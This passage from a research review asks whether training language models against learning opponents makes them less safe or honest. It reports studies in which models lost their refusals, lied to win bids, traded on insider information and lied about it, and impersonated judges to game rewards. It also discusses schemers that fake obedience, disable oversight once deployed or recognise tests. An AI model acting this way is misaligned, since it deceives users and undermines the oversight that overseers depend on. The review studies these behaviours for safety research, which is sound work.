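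Every model became less safe. Shao and colleagues then repeated Absolute Zero's training on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps. The share of safe answers fell gradually throughout. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the share was 59.5% after self-training. A round of safety training then raised it to only 62.75%, still below the starting level.

The decline occurred even though the self-written problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. One possible cause is ordinary forgetting, since many updates on programming puzzles could weaken the habit of refusing harmful requests, which the puzzles never require. Another possible cause applies to the two models that began as plain pretrained models. Such a model may answer a harmful request with rambling text that a judge counts as safe, and training it to answer questions directly could make its replies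 to such requests usable.

Neither explanation involves the proposer. The comparison with the starting model can't show whether the proposer contributed. That would require a comparison with a model trained for as long on a fixed set of similar problems.

Two other systems, AgentGen and SEAgent, became less safe after self-training. SEAgent, which operates a computer, generates harder tasks based on its own recent failures. Before training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, and afterwards it did neither. AgentGen generates environments and planning tasks before training an agent on them, so, as Shao and colleagues describe it, the tasks do not respond to the learner. Its decline suggests that self-training can weaken safety without a proposer that adapts, although its model, data and safety test all differed from Absolute Zero's.

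### The Absolute Zero reasoning trace

Absolute Zero also reports that at step 132 of training, a Llama-3.1-8B model that was about to propose a problem wrote that its aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and recommended continued oversight.

The model's instructions account for much of this language. They tell the proposer to write a program whose output is hard to predict, say that a test subject will have to work it out, and describe the exercise as an IQ test. The proposer's reward for difficulty also encourages it to make the tasks hard. Just before the alarming sentence, the model had set itself the task of designing an absurdly convoluted function that would keep other models and its peers guessing. The passage mostly exaggerates the assignment, though the model added the remark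 about less intelligent humans itself.

Zhao and colleagues mention several such instances but print only one and don't say how many they found. They also don't report how often the same model produced them before training, or after training on fixed problems. The trace is therefore a single example from one small model. The safety tests by Shao and colleagues don't help to interpret it, because they covered the Qwen versions of Absolute Zero and not the Llama one.

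### Competing for customers, voters and attention

A reward for persuading people might damage honesty more than one based on running Python code. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source text, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 people with different life histories.

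El and Zou compared two training methods, both of which update the model's weights. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate whichever of two messages the audience majority preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. The text-feedback method adds a second task, predicting what each audience member thought of the two messages.

To look for side effects, El and Zou had GPT-4o compare each message with its source. They used 1,024 new sources in each domain. The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged:

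| Problem | Qwen before | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Llama before | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in campaigns | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
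| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The rate rose in nine of the ten pairings of model and problem. The exception was Llama's rate of disinformation on social media, which fell under both methods.

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which make small changes look large. Misrepresentation by Qwen rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning, but this amounts to about five more pitches out of 1,024. If the messages are treated as independent, that difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. By the same rough calculation, the two clearest changes are both in social media disinformation under text feedback, which rose by about four standard errors for Qwen and fell by about two for Llama. El and Zou repeated GPT-4o's checks three times but did not repeat the training.

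The link between success and dishonesty is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from Llama trained with different methods. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading, but its win rate against the untrained model rose by only 0.08 to 0.52 percentage points.

The results also depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou reran the experiment with audience members defined by traits such as age, income and education instead of life histories. Across both models, both methods and all five problems, 18 of 20 results worsened with the life-history audience, compared with 13 of 20 with the trait-based audience. Populism and misrepresentation rose with both audiences. With the trait-based audience, disinformation in campaigns did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful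 behaviour fell slightly.

Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, which supports the claim that persuasion learned from simulated customers works on people. The comparisons didn't test whether real customers, who can check a product or leave a bad review, would have rewarded the same false claims during training.

The rival message was a second sample from the same model, the audience was fixed, and training was a single pass over the comparisons. Although the setup is described as competition, the model therefore had no opponent that was also learning. The control was the untrained model. Adding a control fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages would help separate the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of fine-tuning on the model's own writing.

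### Misalignment with no opponent at all

Training can spread bad behaviour without any competition. Shao and colleagues cite work on emergent misalignment by Betley and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model on a fixed set of code examples, chosen because they were insecure, made it misaligned in other domains.

Reward hacking can happen without a learning opponent. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the solver learned to impersonate its judge even though it had no critic, and in the social dilemmas, the model learned to lie while its partner was frozen. Researchers who find dishonesty after self-play therefore need to compare the result with training on a fixed task before attributing it to the opponent's learning.

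### Changes in behaviour without changes in weights

Some reports of agents that "evolve" towards deception involve no training in the usual sense. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts in 50 simulated scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and limitations. GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, which could compare their statements with the profiles.

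After a session, the agent reviewed the transcript, wrote down a strategic lesson and used it to rewrite its own instructions. It did this once, with no gradient updates. These are averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's results for agents that had no explicit permission to deceive:

| Measure | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 88% | 94% |
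| Turns with deceptive content | 48% | 63% |
| Distinct deceptive claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Before training, the agents lied in nearly nine sessions out of ten. During training, deception increased modestly while the win rate rose sixfold, so better salesmanship may explain much of the improvement. The client could not check the agents' claims, and an agent caught lying did not lose reputation in later sessions.

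Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerged as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that a small number of players using a different strategy cannot displace. Showing this would take many rounds in a population containing both honest and deceptive bidders, but they deliberately stopped the experiment after one round of rewriting to avoid long-term drift.

Ying and colleagues also instructed some agents to favour honest strategies, and one of these, Gemini-2.5-Pro, won every bid. They argue that honesty is fragile because strategies learned this way worked less well in nine new scenarios. For Qwen, the honest strategy won in six of the nine (67%), while the deceptive one won in all nine. However, the agents instructed to favour honesty may not have been honest. Under that instruction, the auditor counted an average of more than five deceptive claims per session for Gemini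 and Kimi, compared with about 3.7 for agents with no such guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher figures as greater rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

Memory can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B strategies that it had distilled from three rounds of software tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. Telling the agent to treat the memories only as references raised the rate to 66.9%. In another simulation, a customer service agent behaved safely for 50 rounds, then received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund and soon began giving refunds too freely.

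Agents can also behave differently in a group. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of three in a simulated trading firm where an agent learns confidential information about a merger. It tested seven open models with no additional training. Single agents traded improperly in 35.4% of runs and teams in 68.2%. Single agents traded and then kept lying about it under questioning in 31.0% of runs, compared with 62.2% for teams.

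Dividing these figures shows that, after trading, single agents kept up the deception about 88% of the time and teams about 91%. The increase therefore came mainly from teams trading much more often, since they were only slightly more likely to sustain the lie afterwards. The division of labour may have contributed, because one team member's job was to pass on both public and private market information.

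Because of this result, studies of multi-agent training need to test both trained and untrained agents, alone and in teams. If researchers compared a team of agents trained together with a single untrained agent, and found that the team deceived its manager, they could mistake an effect of working in a group for an effect of training. Onyame and colleagues also found that training on unrelated examples of honest behaviour carried over to the trading task, reducing the teams' improper trades from 68% to 37%.

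### The experiment that would isolate the opponent's learning

To find out whether an opponent's learning affects honesty or safety, researchers would have to train the same starting model in three ways, with the same tasks and grader:

| Opponent | How its weights behave | What the learner faces |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | They stay at one version | A fixed opponent |
| Replayed | They follow a sequence saved from an earlier run | An opponent that changes, but not in response to this learner |
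| Learning | They update after play against this learner | An opponent that changes in response |

Comparing the frozen and replayed conditions would show the effect of meeting a series of different opponents, and comparing the replayed and learning conditions would show the effect of an opponent that adapts to the learner's weaknesses. Without the replayed condition, a difference between the other two could come from more variety or better-matched difficulty rather than adaptation. This problem complicated the comparison in SPIRAL.

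The researchers can replay a proposer's saved problems. In a debate or negotiation, the opponent's replies depend on what the learner says, so the researchers must save the opponent's weights at each stage. The new learner also needs different random samples from the original one, because with the same samples and opponents it would repeat the original run exactly.

The learner and its opponent should have separate weights at first. If they share weights, freezing the opponent also removes the learner's practice in the opponent's role, and that practice could itself teach the model to attack or mislead. A later run with shared weights could measure the effect of that practice.

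Equal computing power must be defined carefully, since a learning opponent uses some of it for its own updates. The simplest approach is to give every learner the same number of samples and updates and report the opponent's computing power separately. The frozen opponent must also be one that the learner sometimes beats and sometimes loses to. Several frozen opponents of different strengths would be better than one.

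The researchers would then test all the models on behavior the training reward did not cover, such as how they handle requests for harmful help, benign requests that look harmful, and conversations in which telling the truth has a downside. A different model from the training grader should judge the responses, and people should check a sample of its decisions. Comparing the models at equal training scores would also help, since a model that has learned more may behave differently for that reason alone.

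Detecting small effects would require large tests. If one condition produced false claims in 5% of answers and another in 6%, each would need about 8,000 test prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Each condition would also need several training runs, because this calculation doesn't account for variation between runs.

Existing studies include parts of this design. The one-sided runs in Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues) compare learning with non-learning players, but the attacker-only runs mainly measure the variety of attacks. The AdvGame experiments by Paulus and colleagues come closer to the design on safety because they include a control with a fixed attacker. However, the defender was trained to resist attacks, so the result provides little evidence about side effects.

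Absolute Zero also includes a partial control, in which Zhao and colleagues trained one model only as a solver. Its average score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the model trained in both roles. As in the similar CompassPlay run, the proposer still changed along with the solver, and the comparison covered only coding and mathematics. The safety tests that Shao and colleagues used would show whether rewarding the proposer affected refusals.

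Researchers could run the AI-LieDar test on the self-play and fixed-opponent models from He and colleagues' social games, using the versions from update 40, when the two won about equally often. This may be the easiest next step for studying honesty, but it would leave out the replayed opponent, which none of these experiments included.

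## Whether a changing opponent alters which goals training favours

Until someone runs such a comparison, predictions about the goals of models trained against learning opponents rest mainly on arguments about what training favours. One common argument starts from the optimal policy, but there may be no optimal policy when the opponent keeps changing.

### The argument from optimality

The argument has four steps:

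1. Reinforcement learning moves a model towards the policy that earns the most reward.
2. After enough training, the model is close to that policy.
3. A capable model that earns nearly as much reward as possible is probably trying to get reward.
4. It will keep trying to get reward after training, even where this conflicts with what its developers want.

Step 2 fails when there is no fixed optimal policy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, training can cycle indefinitely without settling near any particular policy. Step 2 still holds for the solver in Absolute Zero and for an idealised defender in Self-RedTeam, because each has a policy that is best whatever the other player does.

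Even in rock-paper-scissors, there is a best response to the opponent's current play, and each update points roughly towards it. Zero-sum games also have equilibria that stay the same as the opponent changes, and researchers reason from them. *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk on training attackers and defenders together, gives theoretical guarantees that depend on the game converging. But equilibrium play is weak evidence about a player's goals. When both players choose rock, paper and scissors equally often, every move earns the same on average, so a player that cares about its score and one that doesn't can play identically.

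Treating the opponent's learning rule as part of the environment can restore an optimum. The best long-run policy then steers what the opponent learns. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to train such a policy. The first, used by LOLA, estimates how the learner's actions will affect the opponent's next update, but it assumes a particular learning rule and becomes inconsistent if the opponent is also steering. The second counts the learner's reward over many of the opponent's updates, which requires the opponent to update much faster than the learner. Ordinary post-training uses neither method. It credits an answer only with reward from the same game, so it doesn't directly reward the model for steering its opponent over many updates.

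Step 3 is weak even with a frozen opponent, because models with different goals can give the same answers and earn the same reward. Losing the fixed optimum therefore removes one reason to believe the conclusion, but doesn't show that it is false.

### An illustration with 300 rounds

In a hypothetical example, a learner plays 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, scoring 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The opponent plays rock for 100 rounds, then paper for 100, then scissors for 100.

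A player that always chooses paper wins 100 rounds, ties 100 and loses 100, for a total of 0. A player that always beats the last move it saw ties whenever the opponent switches and has to guess in the first round, so it totals about 297. A player that alters the score to record a win every time gets 300. The table adds two other opponents and a player that chooses at random:

| Opponent | Always paper | Beat the last move | Random | Alter the score |
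|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays rock | 300 | About 299 | About 0 | 300 |
| Plays each move for 100 rounds | 0 | About 297 | About 0 | 300 |
| Knows the learner's rule and counters it | −300 | About −299 | About 0 | 300 |

Rotating the opponent's moves removes the habit of playing paper, but it does not separate a player that wants to win from one that wants a high score. Both would play whatever beats the opponent's last move and finish with about 297, as long as neither altered the score.

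Training could separate these motives only if the learner tried altering the score. Suppose it does so in one of four attempts, and that attempt totals 300 while the others total 297 each. GRPO divides each attempt's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so the altered attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 even though its total is only 1% higher than the others. If no attempt alters the score, the update neither encourages nor discourages doing so.

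A changing opponent can also make tampering more rewarding relative to playing the game. Altering the score earns 300 against all three opponents. Always playing paper earns the same against constant rock, but nothing against the opponent that rotates its moves. Against the opponent that predicts the learner, even the adaptive rule loses almost every round.

Rotation also doesn't always favour adaptation. If every run uses the same schedule, a learner can memorise 100 rounds of paper, 100 of scissors and 100 of rock, and win all 300 rounds without watching the opponent. If the opponent changes from rock to paper to scissors every round, a player that chooses whatever beats the opponent's last move only ties.

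### Different motives behind the same play

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model (2025) offers a way to compare such motives. It treats training as a process that selects among cognitive patterns, the parts of a model's internal computation that drive its behaviour. As the follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains, the question is which patterns lead to actions in training that most cause those same patterns to persist and influence deployment. There are three prominent answers:

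| Pattern | What it aims for | In the rock-paper-scissors example |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake | Wants the score |
| Schemer | Influence in deployment, as a means to a long-term goal | Plays well so that developers will deploy it |
| Kludge | A collection of proxies that went with success in training | Has a habit of beating the last move |

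All three can behave the same way during training but differently afterwards. A schemer might disable oversight once deployed, whereas a kludge fitted to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently. The post therefore warns against inferring a motive from reward hacking alone.

The post's claim that the best-performing patterns act alike has a footnote, "Assuming a unique optimum." A changing opponent can violate that assumption. If the most successful behaviour keeps shifting, a narrow kludge, meaning a collection of proxies fitted to one opponent, may fail against the next, while a pattern that works out what will succeed now can carry over. The model would then predict less selection for narrow kludges, but not which of the other two patterns benefits, since a fitness-seeker and a schemer both have reason to adapt.

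A kludge can include adaptive habits, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move, so a constantly changing opponent doesn't have to produce a general desire for reward. The post also acknowledges that its model leaves out many of the concrete ways motives arise, as well as the effect of an AI's own reflection, which might be the main cause of its motives.

### Reinforcement without an optimum

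Some of those paths are central to an argument that a changing opponent has little effect on which goals training favours. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that real reinforcement learning never met the conditions for reaching an optimal policy in the first place.

Value iteration is an algorithm that can provably reach the optimum. It keeps an estimate of the value of every state and repeatedly passes high values back to the states that lead to them. Turner imagines a highly rewarding drug on the other side of the world. After enough repetitions, the drug's value would reach the agent's current state, and the agent would set off to take it. Real agents do not explore every action, partly because some actions would destroy them, so the proof does not imply that they will find and pursue every source of reward.

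Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin, the updates strengthen the robot's habits of recognising trash and carrying it away. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, but it has never been rewarded for seeking the button. It also has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would change it into a robot that no longer clears away trash.

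Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people do not mainly pursue it. Reward also coincides with other things an agent could pursue. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red objects.

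If this is right, a model's goals depend on which games it played and which of its actions the updates reinforced, not on whether training has a fixed optimum. The experiments of Piche and colleagues fit this view. Trained with a selfish reward, their models learned to cooperate with partners that reciprocated and to deceive GPT-5 nano, so the aim of maximising its own payoff doesn't by itself predict how a model treats others.

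The best objection to the claim that little changes is that, if experience shapes a model, an opponent that changes the model's experience could matter a great deal. Turner nearly concedes this when he writes that a broad curriculum may reinforce thoughts about reward across many tasks, while reinforcing each task-specific habit only in its own context. He adds that the same curriculum selects equally strongly for doing the rewarded activities. A varied series of opponents is a broad curriculum. In the rock-paper-scissors example, training would reinforce "play paper" for 100 rounds and penalise it for another 100, while "do what scores" could earn reward throughout.

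The argument is also weaker for language models. It depends partly on reward-focused thoughts being rare early in training, when they could become a main motive. Pretraining exposes a language model to text about reinforcement learning before it receives any reward, and Turner noted that he had not analysed the effect of pretraining. He also limited the essay to model-free policy gradients, methods such as PPO that adjust a policy without planning through a model of the environment. The experiments by Weis and colleagues show that such a method can still produce a policy that learns within a game.

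Reward hacking alone does not show that an agent wants reward. The solver trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to impersonate its judge in most of its answers, but this behaviour would look the same whether it came from a desire for reward or from a habit of inserting comments in the judge's voice. Under Turner's definition, an agent is a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

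### Opponents that punish fixed habits

The idea of an autocurriculum gives the opponent a stronger role. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for a sequence of challenges that learners create for each other. It gives the example of a person alone at a Go board who tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the person finds it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones turns the task into Go.

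In their account, a challenge is a change in how well one policy does compared with others. The learner doesn't need a special incentive to explore, because following its reward in changed circumstances leads it to new behaviour.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, demonstrated this with simulated hide-and-seek. The hiders earned 1 point at each step when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move. The main reward never changed, but the agents went through six stages:

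1. Seekers chased and hiders ran.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb in.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps away and locked them in place.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the shelter.
6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building.

In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo (2020) suggested that agents rewarded for gathering virtual food might learn to communicate or form coalitions during multi-agent training. He expected their most intelligent behaviour to come more from these interactions than from the reward itself, so a prediction based only on the reward would miss most of it. He concluded that training would consistently reinforce motives that help in almost every situation, such as gathering resources and building coalitions.

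Ngo worries that a short period of later training might not remove these motives. If developers fine-tuned such an agent to run a company without hoarding resources for itself, it could lose the desire for resources, or it could infer that appearing obedient would bring it more resources later. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it requires only one extra inference. In the behavioral selection model, an agent that made this inference would be a schemer.

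As a remedy, Ngo suggests rewarding agents during the long multi-agent stage for obeying human instructions, including those that conflict with their existing motives. A commenter objected that agents might learn to obey only because it helps them survive and gain resources. Ngo replied that obedience training could begin much earlier than the fine-tuning, perhaps 20% of the way through training instead of 99%, but he agreed that the concern remained.

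#### An experiment on adaptation

Weis and colleagues tested more directly whether varied opponents teach adaptation. They trained small sequence models, not language models, on a Prisoner's Dilemma lasting 100 rounds. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple players with fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learner had to work out from the play which kind of opponent it faced.

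The learners ended up cooperating with each other. Weis and colleagues explain this with three further experiments:

1. A model trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent and adapt within a single game.
2. They froze this model and trained a new one against it. The new model learned extortion, which means inducing the other player to cooperate while taking the larger share.
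3. When two extorting models trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

This evidence supports the claim that training against changing opponents favours agents that adapt and model others. Selfish training also produced exploitation in one setting and cooperation in another, so cooperation after training is poor evidence that a model values cooperation.

The result suggests that an opponent's learning is not enough to produce cooperation. Models trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection, as did models that trained with the full mixture but knew each opponent's strategy or type from the start. The random strategies in the mixture never changed during training, and the learners adapted because they had to identify many different players.

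Leibo and colleagues write that in a game such as rock-paper-scissors, an autocurriculum may endlessly repeat the same challenges. Forgetting can cause similar repetition in other games, because old strategies become effective again once the learner no longer knows how to beat them. They note that, for this reason, successful self-play methods usually keep a large and varied set of earlier opponents.

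#### From small agents to language models

The evidence from language models is mixed. In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues found that a model trained against a fixed version of Gemini was winning 62.5% of its games by update 384, but self-play improved reasoning more. They think the model had learned to exploit a static opponent, which fits the view that a fixed opponent encourages narrow habits. But results from He and colleagues suggest that much of the difference may be because the model and Gemini were poorly matched in strength early in training.

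In the social dilemmas, Piche and colleagues drew half of the opponents from earlier versions of the model, and ordinary training still led to greedy play. This suggests that adding old checkpoints is not always enough to prevent greedy play. It doesn't directly contradict Weis and colleagues, because earlier versions of one model may vary much less than their random strategies, and ten rounds leave less time to adapt than their 100. A capable model also doesn't necessarily guide opponents towards mutually beneficial outcomes without further training. Piche and colleagues report that their models did this, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did not.

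Ngo's prediction about core motives faces another difficulty. His scenario has a very long multi-agent stage followed by brief fine-tuning, whereas language models have usually had extensive training on text before a comparatively short period of self-play (400 updates in SPIRAL). If early and prolonged training has the most influence, the text may shape a model's motives more than its opponents do. Much longer multi-agent training would weaken this objection.

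### When the grader is the only constant

Opponents change during training, but the grader often stays the same. An exploit of the grader, such as altering the score in the rock-paper-scissors example, can therefore keep earning reward after tactics aimed at a particular opponent have stopped working. On this view, developers should expect reward hacking much like that in training without an opponent, and the grader's strengths and weaknesses should be the best predictor of it.

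Some training problems did not depend on an opponent that was itself learning. Solvers rewarded for agreement came to agree on wrong answers. In El and Zou's study, which used a fixed simulated audience, models mostly became somewhat more misleading even though their instructions told them to remain truthful. A learning opponent may have contributed when critics wrote longer and longer objections, but the incentive came from the judge, which favoured long arguments.

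Agents can also exploit the environment. Box surfing worked because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they were off the ground. Baker and colleagues also saw hiders shield themselves with boxes and run away from the play area. Both hiders and seekers exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics.

Box surfing also gives the best objection to this view. The hiders responded by locking the boxes, which blocked the exploit without any change to the simulator. An opponent that loses when the learner exploits a flaw has an incentive to stop it, if it can notice and respond. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic similarly stopped the solver from impersonating the judge. The grader was the same with and without the critic, so whether the solver learned to hack did not depend on the grader alone.

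This protection fails if the opponent cannot block an exploit. In a cooperative game, the opponent may also have no reason to block it, since both players benefit. The opponent may even learn exploits of its own, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did when it raised trivial objections and invented quotations. A changing opponent can therefore change which exploits succeed, or who uses them, without making the grader reliable.

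High reward from a fixed grader is also compatible with more than one motive. A kludge that has learned particular exploits and a fitness-seeker that looks for new ones may both earn it, because the grader rewards exploits. The difference between them may appear only when a new exploit becomes available.

### One set of weights in every role

When one model plays every role, training may teach it to pursue whatever aim the prompt assigns. In SPIRAL, the same weights play both sides of a game, and the prompt assigns the side. A consistent desire for player 1 to win would help in one role and hurt in the other, so training selects against it and favours trying to win for the assigned side. The model's apparent goals would then depend on the prompt, and its skill at attacking might stay hidden until someone prompted it to attack.

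Some findings support this. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that, with one version of their rewards, the helpful and sneaky roles developed distinct styles that the verifier could recognise. Self-RedTeam trained one set of weights both to attack and to defend, so a user might be able to prompt the model to act as the attacker.

Other findings suggest that the separation is incomplete. The Llama attacker in Self-RedTeam refused to write about a quarter of its attacks, which suited the defender's role rather than its own. Training can also override the role given in a prompt by moving the model towards what earns reward. In work by Kenton and colleagues, a critic told to confirm correct solutions stopped doing so, and a solver told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems anyway.

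The strongest objection is that a model whose goal was to win, or to score highly, on whichever side it played would also switch sides on request. Its behaviour would depend on the prompt while its underlying goal stayed the same. In the behavioral selection model, role-following could be a kludge, but a fitness-seeker or a schemer could also produce it.

Sharing weights may also affect behaviour less than this view implies. Baker and colleagues used shared weights in their main experiments but found that agents with separate weights went through the same six stages, though they needed more games. Their agents received no instructions in language, so this result is little evidence of whether a language model will treat its role as part of a prompt to obey.

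### Predictions for each method

These views often predict different failures for the same method. The table lists the failure that seems most likely given what moves and what stays fixed:

| Method | What moves | What is fixed | Predicted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | The model's own earlier answers | Example answers | Imitation of the examples' faults |
| Preference games | The opposing policy | Judge | Answers that suit the judge's biases |
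| Absolute Zero | Problems, proposer and solver | Python and the reward rules | Problems that are hard but not useful |
| Co-RL | Both models, and so the labels | Questions and the voting rule | Agreement on wrong answers |
| SPIRAL | The opponent, which shares the model's weights | Rules of the games | Tactics that work only against recent opponents |
| Self-RedTeam | Attacks and answers | Classifier | Harmful answers that the classifier misses, and a usable attacker |
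| Solver–critic debate | Solver and critic | Judge | Misleading objections |
| Prover–verifier games | Both prover roles, and the verifier between rounds | Correct answers | Deceptions fitted to the latest verifier |
| Ordinary training in social dilemmas | Both players | Payoffs | Mutual defection |

In the first four rows, one can predict the failure mainly from the fixed column. The changing opponent matters more in SPIRAL, prover–verifier games and social dilemmas, where an action that succeeds against one player may fail against another. Predicting failures in Self-RedTeam and solver–critic debate requires both columns, because the judge's weaknesses determine which falsehoods can succeed, while the other player affects which of those falsehoods a model finds and which survive criticism.

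The evidence for these predictions is mixed. Ordinary training in social dilemmas did lead to greedy play, critics did learn to raise misleading objections, and the proposer in a CompassPlay experiment learned to copy existing theorems under new names. But SPIRAL's win rate against an outside model rose, which suggests that it learned more than how to beat its recent opponents.

Some safety failures do not fit the table well. The Absolute Zero models became less likely to refuse harmful requests, although the reward rules did not encourage harmful answers or discourage refusals. If the existing habit of refusing weakened, this fits Turner's emphasis on experience, because refusals could decline without any reward-seeking pattern. The similar decline in AgentGen suggests that a changing opponent may not have been necessary.

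Much of the evidence on dishonesty, including He and colleagues' main experiment and El and Zou's work, comes from training without a learning opponent. This favours explanations based on the reward, but the pattern may also reflect which models researchers chose to test for honesty.

### A test that separates the motives

Researchers cannot tell from high scores whether a model's goal is to win or to collect points. To separate the two after training, they could give models trained against frozen, replayed and learning opponents a new game in which the loser receives the points. They would state this rule clearly but wouldn't tell the models whether to win or to collect points.

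When losing earns points, a model with a habit of winning would still play to win, while a model whose goal was points would try to lose. If the model followed the role assigned by the prompt, adding "try to win" or "earn as many points as possible" would largely determine its choice. If training against changing opponents mainly taught adaptation, models trained this way should change tactics faster when the rule is revealed only through feedback, whichever result they were pursuing.

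Researchers would need to repeat the test many times with different wording, because a language model might assume that they want points. The test would also miss a schemer that recognised it as a test, because such a model would choose whichever answer seemed most likely to get it deployed, regardless of the kind of opponent it had trained against.
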